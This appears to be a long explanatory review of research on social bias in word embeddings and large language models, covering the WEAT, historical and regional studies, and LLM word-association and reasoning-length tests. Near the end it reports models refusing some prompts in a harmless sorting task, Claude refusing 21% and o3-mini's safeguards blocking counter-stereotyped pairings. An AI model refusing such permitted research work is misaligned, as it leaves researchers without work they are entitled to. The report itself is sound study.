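A word's position between "he" and "she" describes the gender association of that one word. Psychologists measure people's biases about whole categories, such as flowers and insects, so comparing people with word vectors requires a test that works on lists of words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) presented such a test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). The paper is the final version of a 2016 draft by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues. Steed and Caliskan later adapted the test to pictures.

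### The arithmetic of the test

The WEAT needs two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. In the flower test, X contains flowers, Y insects, A pleasant words and B unpleasant words. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

A positive score means that the word lies closer to the pleasant words. The test statistic compares the two target lists:

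S = sum of the scores in X − sum of the scores in Y

The effect size puts the same comparison on a standard scale:

d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / standard deviation of all the scores

Suppose two flowers score 0.10 and 0.06, and two insects score −0.02 and −0.06. The means are 0.08 and −0.04, which differ by 0.12. The four scores together have a variance of 0.004, so their standard deviation is about 0.063. The effect size is 0.12/0.063, or about 1.9.

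That is close to the maximum of 2. If all the flowers had one score and all the insects had another, the standard deviation would be half the gap between them, and d would be 2. Variation within the lists can only lower it. The size of the scores doesn't affect d, so dividing all four by ten would still give 1.9. A large effect size therefore means that the two lists separate cleanly, but the associations themselves may be strong or weak.

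A permutation test then estimates how likely the result would be by chance. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal lists in every possible way, and counts how often the statistic S is higher than for the real lists. Four words allow only six divisions. The real one gives S = 0.24 and none of the others gives a higher value, so the p-value by this formula is zero. But the real division had a one in six chance of ranking highest even if the words were assigned at random, so the result is weak evidence despite the large effect size. With eight words per list there are 12,870 divisions, so it would be much stronger evidence if the real one had the highest S.

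### What the vectors reproduced

Caliskan and colleagues downloaded GloVe vectors of 300 numbers per word, which GloVe's developers had trained on 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from published psychological studies, which made it harder to pick words that would give the desired answer. The flower test used 25 flowers (such as "aster" and "tulip"), a matching list of insects, a list of pleasant words (such as "caress" and "rainbow") and a list of unpleasant words (such as "filth" and "vomit").

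The table compares their effect sizes with those from the Implicit Association Test (IAT) studies that supplied the words. The last column comes from a rerun on word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News.

| Association | People | GloVe, web text | word2vec, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
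| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Maths with male words, arts with female words | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science with male words, arts with female words | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental illness temporary, physical illness permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

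All eight GloVe results pass the 5% significance threshold, and so do all the word2vec results except the one for age. As in the picture tests, only the direction of each result can be compared with the human results, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words rather than people. The 1.81 for career and family therefore doesn't mean that web text is more sexist than the 39,000 or so people whose average was 0.72.

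The choice of words may also affect what the tests measure. The "mental illness" list consists of words such as "sad", "gloomy" and "tearful", which describe passing moods as well as depression, so their closeness to "brief" may have little to do with attitudes to illness. The longer list of unpleasant words includes "poverty" and "jail". African American names could lie near those words because of what news stories report about people's circumstances, even if no writer expresses dislike.

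Another test partly addresses that worry. It used the names from a well-known field experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to 1,300 job advertisements and found that applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In the GloVe vectors, these names gave an effect size of 1.50 with the long lists of attribute words and 1.28 with a shorter pair of lists, which had general words such as "joy" and "awful" in place of "poverty" and "jail". In the news vectors, the figures were 1.24 and 0.72. Caliskan and colleagues offer this as support for the idea that implicit bias helps to explain the employers' behaviour. The support is fairly indirect, because the employers are not the people who wrote the web text.

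### Occupations and first names

Caliskan and colleagues also wanted to know whether the vectors contain facts. Their Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT) gives each target word a separate score, which researchers can then compare with a real-world number:

score(w) = (average cosine of w with A − average cosine of w with B) / standard deviation of the cosines of w with all the words in A and B

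When A contained female words and B contained male words, the scores of 50 occupations correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jordan, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women. The researchers suggest that this correlation was lower because their name statistics came from the 1990 census.

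Word vectors represent single words, so the researchers shortened job titles such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and left out occupations that couldn't be shortened this way. Some names, such as Will, are also ordinary words, so the researchers discarded the fifth of the names whose vectors least resembled those of other names. Neither step looks likely to have created such strong correlations.

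### A century of books and a year of tweets

If word vectors reflect the society that produced their training text, those trained on older text should reflect earlier stereotypes. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues tested this in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018). They used nine sets of vectors, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on American books and other historical texts. They averaged the vectors for female words and, separately, those for male words, then measured how much closer each occupation's vector was to one average than to the other.

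In every decade, this measure correlated with women's share of the occupations, although some of the correlations were modest, the weakest accounting for about 12% of the variation. Modern Google News vectors accounted for 50%, a correlation of about 0.71. The researchers used different vectors, occupations and formulas from Caliskan and colleagues, any of which might explain why the correlation is lower than their 0.90. As women entered occupations from the 1950s to the 1990s, the vectors for those occupations moved steadily towards the female words.

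Descriptions of people changed too. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 and had left the top hundred by 1990. The adjectives most associated with Asian surnames in 1910 included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive", which are closer to present-day stereotypes of Asian Americans. Garg and colleagues compared such results with surveys from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Princeton students said which traits they thought typical of Chinese people. Changes in the vectors accounted for 47% of the variation in how the students' answers changed between 1933 and 1969, though this rests on at most 15 traits. The method identified ethnic groups by surname, so it couldn't cover Black Americans, who share many surnames with White Americans.

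In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2019), Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues compared places instead of decades. They trained separate vectors on English-language tweets from 99 countries and from the 50 US states and Washington, D.C., then measured how far themed sets of words leaned towards female words. Women tended to have more political power in countries where words about government leaned further towards female words, and this lean accounted for 28% of the variation between countries. Across the US regions, women earned less relative to men where words such as "dangerous" and "scary" leaned further towards female words, and this lean accounted for 51% of the variation. None of four sets of random words accounted for more than 9%. Friedman and colleagues posted a version of the paper in January 2026, but its tweets all date from 2018.

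These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers compared many themes with 23 statistics, so some strong correlations would occur by chance. They also chose the best words for each theme using a fifth of the countries, then included those countries when they measured the fit. English tweets from a country where few people speak English may come mostly from elites, expatriates or tourists. The general pattern, in which political words track political gaps and words about work track economic ones, is more convincing than any single number.

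### How neutral words can fail the test

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that a WEAT score can differ from zero even when a word has no bias in the text. This happens because WEAT uses cosine similarity, which divides by the vectors' lengths, and a vector's length depends on how common its word is. In the kinds of vectors they consider, the squared length changes linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency.

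Suppose a target word is neutral between two attribute words because its inner product with each is 2. If the target word has length 2, and the attribute words have lengths 4 and 5 because one is more common than the other, the cosines are 2/(2 × 4) = 0.25 and 2/(2 × 5) = 0.20. The word's score is the difference, 0.05, when it should be 0. Under the assumptions of the proof, such a word scores 0 only if the two attribute words are equally common.

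Comparing two target lists cancels this error only if both lists are equally similar to the attribute words overall. A second neutral word of the same length, with inner products of 1 instead of 2, would have cosines of 0.125 and 0.10 and a score of 0.025, so the WEAT would find a difference between two neutral words.

This problem affects gender tests less than tests of pleasantness, because "man" and "woman", or "boy" and "girl", are about equally common in most texts, while pleasant and unpleasant words don't come in pairs like these.

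Ethayarajh and colleagues also showed that the choice of words can easily decide a bias test's outcome. They compared "door" with "curtain", using one attribute word on each side.

| Attribute words | Effect size | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| masculine, feminine | 2.0 | 0.0 | "door" more male |
| woman, man | 2.0 | 0.0 | "door" more female |
| girlish, boyish | −2.0 | 0.5 | inconclusive |

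With a single word in each target list, the standard deviation is always half the gap between the two words' scores, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the gap is. The p-value is also uninformative because it can only be 0 or 0.5. Two words can be divided between the lists in only two ways, and the formula counts only divisions that score higher than the actual one.

This is an extreme case. Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from psychologists and used at least six words in each, so nobody could have contrived their results this way. The example is a better argument against using short lists that researchers write themselves, and against treating an effect size near 2 as proof of a strong bias.

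### Rare names and regional prejudice

Frequency caused a more damaging problem for research on race. For *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. Most areas had too few tweets to train good vectors from scratch, so the researchers trained one set of vectors on a sample from all the areas, then continued the training on 500,000 tweets from each area. They ran the WEAT on each area's vectors, with African American and European American names as the groups, and compared the scores with five other measures of local prejudice or division.

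The table shows the correlations before and after the researchers controlled for one other characteristic of each area. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Local measure | No controls | Black share of population controlled | Frequency of Black names controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias on the IAT | 0.23* | 0.12* | 0.06 |
| Openly stated preference for White people | 0.23* | 0.16* | 0.10 |
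| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Controlling for poverty, education, population and region left the link with implicit bias almost unchanged, at 0.22. The link nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for how often Black names appeared in the tweets relative to White names. Even before these controls, three of the five correlations were in the opposite direction from what was expected, with higher WEAT scores in areas where White residents expressed less racial resentment.

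Van Loon and colleagues explain the WEAT scores by word frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and word vectors tend to place common words near other common words and rare words near other rare words. Rare names therefore end up nearer to negative words, whatever people write about the people who have them. Black names are rare in tweets from places where few Black people live, so WEAT scores are high there. On this account, the test mostly measured the racial makeup of the local population indirectly.

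The correlation of 0.06 was not significant, so the WEAT added no detectable information to a simple count of names. Local language could still contain prejudice, because with 214 areas a weak link could easily go undetected.

The same artefact could affect the original test on web text. Caliskan and colleagues deleted African American names that were too rare, then deleted the same number of European American names at random. This kept the lists the same length but did not match the names by frequency. A 2021 study by Wolfe and Caliskan, cited by van Loon and colleagues, found that the measured bias against names of ethnic minorities was highly correlated with how often the names appeared. The drop from 1.41 to 0.58 in the smaller news corpus also shows that the result for names depends on which vectors are used, although Caliskan and colleagues attribute the drop to noisier data on rare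 words.

### Whether the scores predict what software does

Engineers care about word vectors mainly because other software uses them. When the 2017 paper appeared, Google Translate turned Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." These translations fit the associations in the vectors, but they don't show that a higher WEAT score leads to worse behaviour in the software that uses the vectors.

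Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias measured in word vectors correlates with bias in the software that uses them. They trained word2vec vectors and fastText vectors, which also use parts of words. They made versions with more or less bias by either removing some stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the text before training or moving selected vectors closer together or further apart afterwards. For each version, they calculated WEAT scores and trained software for coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and for detecting hate speech in English and Spanish.

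For coreference, they measured how much better the software did on sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", than on the same sentences with the pronoun's gender changed. This gap had a moderate positive correlation with the WEAT for word2vec and none for fastText. For hate speech, they compared accuracy on tweets aimed at different groups and found mostly no correlation with the WEAT, and sometimes a negative one. The researchers concluded that nobody should use the WEAT to judge whether a method has made software fairer, though they still consider it a good way to describe bias in human writing.

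That conclusion depended on the word lists. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, noticed that the standard lists often measured a different bias from the one in the application. A link between men and mathematics may reveal little about whether software expects a secretary to be a woman. They produced 45 versions of the vectors, using the occupations and pronouns from the coreference test both to alter the vectors and to calculate the WEAT. The correlation between the WEAT and the stereotyped errors was then between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 for the standard lists.

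Matching the words didn't help much with hate speech, where the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference software has to link one word with another, which is close to what the WEAT measures, whereas a hateful word doesn't by itself make a tweet hateful. Even for coreference, a WEAT score of zero didn't mean the software was fair, because there was still a gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 between the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences.

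Studies of language models still disagree about whether biased associations carry over into behaviour. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) measured a model's underlying associations and its behaviour on tasks in the same way, and found that biases can carry over from one to the other. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) calls the earlier findings mixed and points out that much of the early evidence comes from word vectors and tasks that differ greatly from today's automated decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a score for internal associations can change while behaviour stays the same, and that researchers increasingly treat bias as a set of measurements that depend on context.

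### Which findings survive

The link between occupations and gender is the most secure result. It appears with different texts, training methods and formulas, it agrees with census data that the vectors did not directly contain, and the gendered words used to measure it have similar frequencies. The association of flowers with pleasantness is also consistent across the two sets of vectors, though word frequency could have contributed to its size.

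The racial results are much less secure. In vectors trained on web text, names do lie at different distances from pleasant words, and software that uses the vectors would inherit that difference whatever caused it. But the difference isn't good evidence of hostility in the text unless researchers also account for how often the names appear. Ranking places by prejudice using WEAT scores looks unsafe for the same reason. The test has worked as a guide to the behaviour of software when the test words matched those in the task and the task depended on links between individual words.

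Caliskan and colleagues also raised the possibility that the statistics of language reflect every implicit human bias. They reproduced the associations in all ten of their tests, but these results can't settle the broader claim because they chose tests of widely shared attitudes for which suitable word lists existed.

### A fact or a stereotype

The most secure finding is that the gender associations of occupations closely follow the census, so the vectors may simply contain true information about who does which job. Caliskan and colleagues call these associations "veridical", meaning truthful, and treat them separately from the racial ones.

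The argument for keeping correct associations is that a program without them would make more mistakes overall. People defend employers who use group averages in the same way. Some conclude that there is nothing wrong with a stereotype that matches the statistics, and that researchers who object to it are objecting to the labour market.

Part of this argument rests on a misreading of the correlation. A correlation of 0.90 means that the vectors put occupations in roughly the right order with roughly the right relative spacing, but the differences between occupations could still all be too large or too small. If women made up 40%, 50% and 60% of three occupations and a model's estimates were 20%, 50% and 80%, the correlation would still be 1. A correlation therefore can't detect the kind of amplification that Ethayarajh and colleagues found for words such as "nurse".

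Garg and colleagues found more direct evidence that the vectors reflect something besides who holds each job. In each decade's vectors, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women lay closer to male words. The researchers also used Americans' ratings of how stereotypically male or female various occupations were. They calculated how far each rating departed from what women's share of the occupation would predict, and did the same for the occupation's gender association in the Google News vectors. The two sets of departures had a correlation of 0.81, so when people rated an occupation as more feminine than women's share would predict, its association in the vectors was usually more feminine than predicted too.

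Still, some associations are surely accurate, and the question remains for those. The 2016 draft by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues distinguished prejudice from other biases only by its consequences. The 2017 version differs slightly. It calls a bias "stereotyped" if it comes from parts of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and reserves "prejudiced" for actions taken on the basis of such a bias. Under either version, a link between nurses and women could be harmless in a study of the labour market and prejudiced in software that screens male applicants for nursing jobs. This view is hard to apply in practice because people have to decide whether to use a model before they can see the consequences of using it.

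The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias*, argues that careful data collection doesn't remove bias. She imagines a program that learns from examples to predict from people's ages whether they are good with computers. The examples might mislead because an engineer gathered them at a library on the day teenagers were teaching older people to use social media, or because whoever labelled them was prejudiced. But a perfect random sample could show the same pattern if older people really are worse with computers on average. She adds that this pattern implies nothing about older people's natural abilities, since it may result from discrimination in society. She accepts that stopping a program from relying on proxies for age or race may make its judgements less accurate, and concludes that no purely algorithmic solution exists.

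Philosophers also disagree about whether an accurate association is a bias at all. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, defends a neutral definition like the technical one, in which a bias is anything that settles a question the evidence leaves open. Human vision, for example, interprets shapes as if they were lit from above, and usually gets them right as a result. On this definition the nurse association is a bias even if it is accurate, and deciding whether it is a bad one takes further argument. Thomas Kelly, whose rival account Johnson reviews, defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. On that definition, an accurate association might satisfy the norm of following the evidence, but using it could still violate a moral norm, such as treating people with respect. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, argues that human biases do harm when they operate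 in the wrong environment, and that the fault lies in that environment.

Other critics accept the statistics but object to how people use them. In Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, the philosopher Jessie Munton discusses how an accurate generalisation about a group can go wrong when someone applies it to a new situation. For instance, a program may apply the 2015 employment figures for American workers to hospitals elsewhere or ten years later. Puddifoot, in *Stereotyping*, argues that whether applying a stereotype makes a judgement about an individual more accurate depends on several factors, and that this happens less easily than some philosophers suppose. *The Specter of Normative Conflict* asks whether someone should believe that a Black man standing outside a restaurant is a valet because experience seems to support the guess. If he is a diner,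 the belief may wrong him even if the guess was reasonable.

The accuracy argument is strongest when nothing else is known about a person, but software seldom has to make a judgement with so little information. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give the sentence "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". Anyone who understands it will see that the farmer was probably the one screaming, and is therefore a woman. Software that relies on the usual sex of nurses and farmers will decide that "she" is the nurse. The statistics about both jobs can be correct, but the software has given them more weight than the better evidence in the sentence.

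## Stereotyped associations in large language models

Large language models calculate a new vector each time a word appears, using the words around it. This lets them, at least in principle, represent a particular nurse as a man, which software with one fixed vector for each word can't do. Developers also give most of these models a second round of training that discourages stereotyped answers. The use of context and the extra training both affect when a stereotype shows up in a model's output, but neither necessarily removes the association that the model learned from text.

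### How a sentence changes a word's vector

BERT, a language model from 2018, starts with a fixed vector for each word, much as word2vec does. The vectors then pass through 12 layers of calculation. Each layer updates every word's vector with information from the other words in the text, and training determines how much each of those words counts.

Suppose "plumber" starts 3 units towards the male end of a gender direction and "she" lies 5 units towards the female end. If a layer mixes 80% of the first vector with 20% of the second, "plumber" moves to 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4, still on the male side. A 60–40 mix would move it to −0.2, just on the female side. Real layers are more complicated, but the other words in a sentence can likewise weaken a word's usual association without reversing it.

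Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested whether a Dutch BERT they had trained from scratch on 508 books associates job titles with gender. To find a gender direction, they collected the vectors of words such as "koning" (king) and "koningin" (queen) from real sentences and trained a linear classifier to separate the male words from the female ones, which it did with more than 92% accuracy. They then put job titles into short sentences, such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"), and checked whether the title's vector fell on the male or female side.

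The job title landed on the side matching the gender of the sentence's subject in 82.5% of sentences that fitted Dutch employment statistics, but in only 43.7% of those that went against them. The result depended heavily on the form of the title. Some Dutch titles have a female ending, such as "directrice" (female director). The unmarked form, "directeur", was historically male but is now used for everyone. In sentences about women in mostly male jobs, titles with a female ending landed on the female side 83% of the time, and unmarked titles only 9% of the time.

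The accuracy figures for unmarked titles also show how often the vector fell on the female side for each kind of subject.

| Unmarked job title | Man as subject | Woman as subject |
|---|---|---|
| Job done mostly by men | 7% | 9% |
| Job done mostly by women | 60% | 60% |

Replacing "man" with "woman" made almost no difference. Klein and colleagues describe the pattern as a male default, which fits the first row but fits the second less well, because most of the vectors there fell on the female side even when the sentence was about a man. The job seems to have mattered more than the subject's gender or a general preference for men.

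Counting sides misses any shift that doesn't cross the middle, like the one from 3 to 1.4. The model may also have stored the subject's gender in the vector for "woman", or in a different direction of the vector for the job. The researchers didn't test what the model would write. The model was also trained on only about 26 million words, which is tiny by current standards, so larger models may use context much better. Still, the experiment shows that a context-dependent vector can fail to reflect a plain statement in its own sentence.

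### Training a model to give acceptable answers

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a racist paragraph in the same style. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. This training is often called alignment because it is meant to align the model's answers with human values. It makes approved answers more likely in situations like the ones people judged but may have little effect elsewhere.

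Large language models can appear unbiased on standard tests. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 ambiguous questions, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, hadn't worked hard enough. It correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. It also wrote about different social groups in a similar tone, and treated them almost equally in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

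The researchers then tried a less direct approach, the LLM Word Association Test. They gave the model a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and asked it to write one of the labels after each word. Half the words might be about weddings and family, and half about offices and careers. The researchers didn't mention stereotypes or ask the model for an opinion.

In one example, GPT-4 assigned 14 school subjects to "girl" or "boy". It gave "girl" five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score adds the two stereotyped shares and subtracts 1:

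score = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 means no overall link, and −1 means every pairing goes against it. When GPT-4 had to write "black" or "white" after each of eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words, it put "white" after all the pleasant ones and "black" after all the unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus, three sizes of Llama 2 and a small model called Alpaca. On average, the models' pairings were biased for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The bias was strongest for race, although there was none for names of Asian and Hispanic origin. No model refused to do the task.

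The researchers also tested whether the pairings were related to the decisions a model makes. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a young married couple, Julia and Ben, then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. It was also more likely to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs. When GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, a one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group by about 2.7, which would raise a 50% chance to about 73%.

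The link between GPT-4's word pairings and its decisions may partly come from the study's design. The pairings were in the model's context when it made each decision, and the decisions used the same themes as the word lists. Its answers were less biased when it assessed one person at a time than when it divided two roles between two people, but many real decisions, including most hiring, are comparisons. The pairings also predicted decisions better than a WEAT-style score did, though that score came from separate OpenAI embedding models because GPT-4's own vectors aren't public.

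### Race or colour

Outsiders can't tell from GPT-4's results what alignment changed, because they have no access to the model before alignment. Meta published both the unaligned and aligned versions of Llama 3, and *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared them using direct and indirect prompts matched in length and content. For instance, a direct prompt asked how far the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet", while the indirect prompt asked it to pair up the same words.

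| Llama 3 70B | Biased answers to direct questions | "Black" paired with the negative word |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| After alignment | 8.1% | 91.4% |
| Unbiased model | 0% | 50% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the bias in direct answers but made the word pairings much more one-sided. Part of the increase in one-sidedness could be because the aligned model follows instructions better. A model that hasn't learned to do so may answer more erratically, which pulls its score towards 50%.

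Sun and colleagues' more specific explanation is that the aligned model treats "black" and "white" as colours. When they replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the share of biased pairings fell to 38.5%, below the neutral level. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the share was 93.6%, almost the same as in the ordinary version. They also copied the smaller Llama 3 8B's internal representation of "black" from a pairing task into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The aligned version favoured colour, while the original gave both about equal weight. Inserting a representation that was clearly about race reduced the share of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%.

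They conclude that the model's safety training doesn't take effect because the model doesn't detect that the task is about race. Alternatively, some of these pairings may not be racial stereotypes. English speakers talk of black moods and black days, and a model that treats "black" as a colour may be repeating those idioms. This would weaken the most striking results on race from the word test, including GPT-4's perfect score, but it wouldn't explain the job recommendations, which used people's names.

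### What a high score means

The word test has no neutral answer. A model can disagree with a direct statement about women and science, but in this test it has to write either "girl" or "boy" after "physics". As with the pictures of gloved cooks, a forced choice can turn a weak tendency into uniform answers. The score therefore shows how consistently a model's associations point in one direction, but is a much poorer measure of how strong they are.

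Bai and colleagues found higher scores in larger models and suggest that these retain more of what they learned before alignment. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026), which used the test on medical topics, reports average scores of 0.47 for DeepSeek-Chat and 0.45 for GPT-4o but only 0.22 for the very small Qwen3-0.6B. Larger models may have learned more stereotypes, but random answers score about 0, so a small model could also score low because it fails to follow the task.

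Researchers often describe the test as a measure of implicit bias, by analogy with the human IAT. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) checked the analogy by giving the word test to people. Straattaal ("street language") is Dutch mixed with words from English and from Surinamese, Moroccan and Antillean languages. Forty Dutch speakers chose between a name such as Mohamed and a name such as Thomas for each of six Straattaal words, including "doekoe" (money), and for each word's standard Dutch equivalent.

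The participants' average score was 0.84. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, they assigned every Straattaal word to the name associated with a migration background and every standard word to the other name. The researchers think that participants noticed the two kinds of words and sorted them deliberately. The test is indirect because it doesn't ask for an opinion, but if the researchers are right, it doesn't capture the quick, automatic responses that the IAT is designed to measure. A high score from a language model is evidence of an association in its answers, and calling that association "implicit" adds little.

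### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The text a model has written becomes context for what it writes next, so a line such as "this looks like a gender stereotype" can change the pairings that follow.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the word test with and without such reasoning. They used the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study and repeated each test 50 times per model and setting. The table gives the average scores.

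| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the average score by about 69% for both OpenAI and Anthropic models, and by up to 91% in some settings. It made no significant difference for Gemini or Llama. The comparison for Anthropic's Claude is the best controlled, because the researchers could switch reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they had to compare two different models, which may differ in other ways. Llama had no reasoning mode, so they only told it to think step by step.

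Across all the models, reasoning had the largest effect on pairings of race with guilt and of gender with career. It had almost no effect on pairings involving skin tone or weight, which used labels such as "dark" and "light" or "fat" and "thin". Apsel and Jones point out that these words have common meanings unrelated to people. This agrees with the Llama 3 results, in which a model was more likely to avoid stereotyped associations when it interpreted a word as being about race.

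A second experiment tested whether reasoning weakens word associations in general. People mostly write about causing damage or illness, although the word "cause" isn't negative in itself, while "restore" tends to appear near words such as "peace" and "health". The models rated such words about equally pleasant when asked directly, but in the pairing task they tended to put "cause" with unpleasant words and "restore" with pleasant ones. Reasoning did not reduce this tendency in any of the models.

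The most likely explanation is that reasoning gives a model a chance to apply what it learned in alignment, which covered race and gender but not the connotations of "restore". Gemini and Llama also went through alignment, so it is unclear why reasoning didn't help them. A lower score also doesn't prove that the association is weaker, because a model that recognises the test can score zero by deliberately giving Julia and Ben half of each list. Apsel and Jones didn't check the reasoning text for this.

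People can override a quick association by thinking it over, but the same may not be true of language models. In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) built networks of linked words from free associations, which stand for quick thinking, and from dictionary definitions and categories, which stand for careful thinking. In the networks based on human data, the definitions and categories contained less gender bias than the free associations. The networks from two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, showed no such consistent difference. The study didn't test models that reason before they answer, so it can't explain the drop in Claude's scores.

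### What longer reasoning might reveal

The human IAT measures how long people take to respond. A rough equivalent for a reasoning model is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its intermediate text. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, used this count to build a test closer to the original IAT.

Each prompt gave the model a rule and a word to sort. Under the stereotyped rule, men belonged with career and women with family, so the right answer for "Steve" was "career". Under the opposite rule, it was "family". The rule determined the answer, so the model didn't have to express a preference. The researchers ran ten such tests, using nearly the same word lists as Caliskan and colleagues had used for word vectors, and sent 12,920 prompts to each of three commercial models.

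OpenAI's o3-mini used on average 53% more reasoning tokens under rules that went against the usual association, and the difference was significant in nine of the ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller differences in eight tests. Two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B, mostly followed the same pattern.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern from the other models on race and gender. It used about 67 more tokens when the rule paired men with career and women with family than when the rule reversed the pairs. But it matched the other models on flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, and young and old people.

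Extra tokens could indicate an association. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they read a question and tend to reflect for much longer when their reasoning contradicts that guess. A model whose first guess for "Steve" is "career" would therefore write more before answering "family". The flower test supports this reading, because all five models used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words, and caution is an unlikely explanation for that result.

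Caution is a better explanation for Claude's reversal. Claude discussed the task's relevance to bias in 88% of its reasoning, compared with less than 4% for the other models whose reasoning the researchers could read. It also refused 21% of the prompts, and 84% of those refusals came under the stereotyped rules. The researchers left refusals out of the main analysis, so refusals didn't produce the extra tokens, but Claude may have hesitated on the same kinds of prompts that it sometimes refused. However, Claude mentioned the IAT by name 1,231 times under the counter-stereotyped rules and only 441 times under the stereotyped ones, which doesn't fit this explanation because the stereotyped rules on race and gender produced the longer reasoning.

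Some of the extra text may have other causes. A rule that puts all men under "family" is odd, so a model might check whether the user has swapped two words by mistake. Lee and Lai analysed the topics of the reasoning text and found that the topics didn't readily explain the differences in length. OpenAI doesn't release o3-mini's reasoning, so outsiders can't check why the model's effect was among the largest.

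The length of the text is also an uncertain measure of effort. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which removing half of a model's reasoning barely affected its performance. If much of the text doesn't influence the answer, a longer passage doesn't necessarily mean that the question was harder for the model.

Both association and caution probably affect token counts, and for race and gender they can have opposite effects. A model with a strong stereotype and strong caution might therefore show no difference in token counts. Comparing social tests with tests about flowers, and recording refusals, can help to separate the two effects. o3-mini refused less often than Claude, but 85% of its refusals came under the counter-stereotyped rules. Lee and Lai consider this worrying because it suggests that the model's safeguards sometimes block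 the counter-stereotyped pairing.

### Counting mistakes

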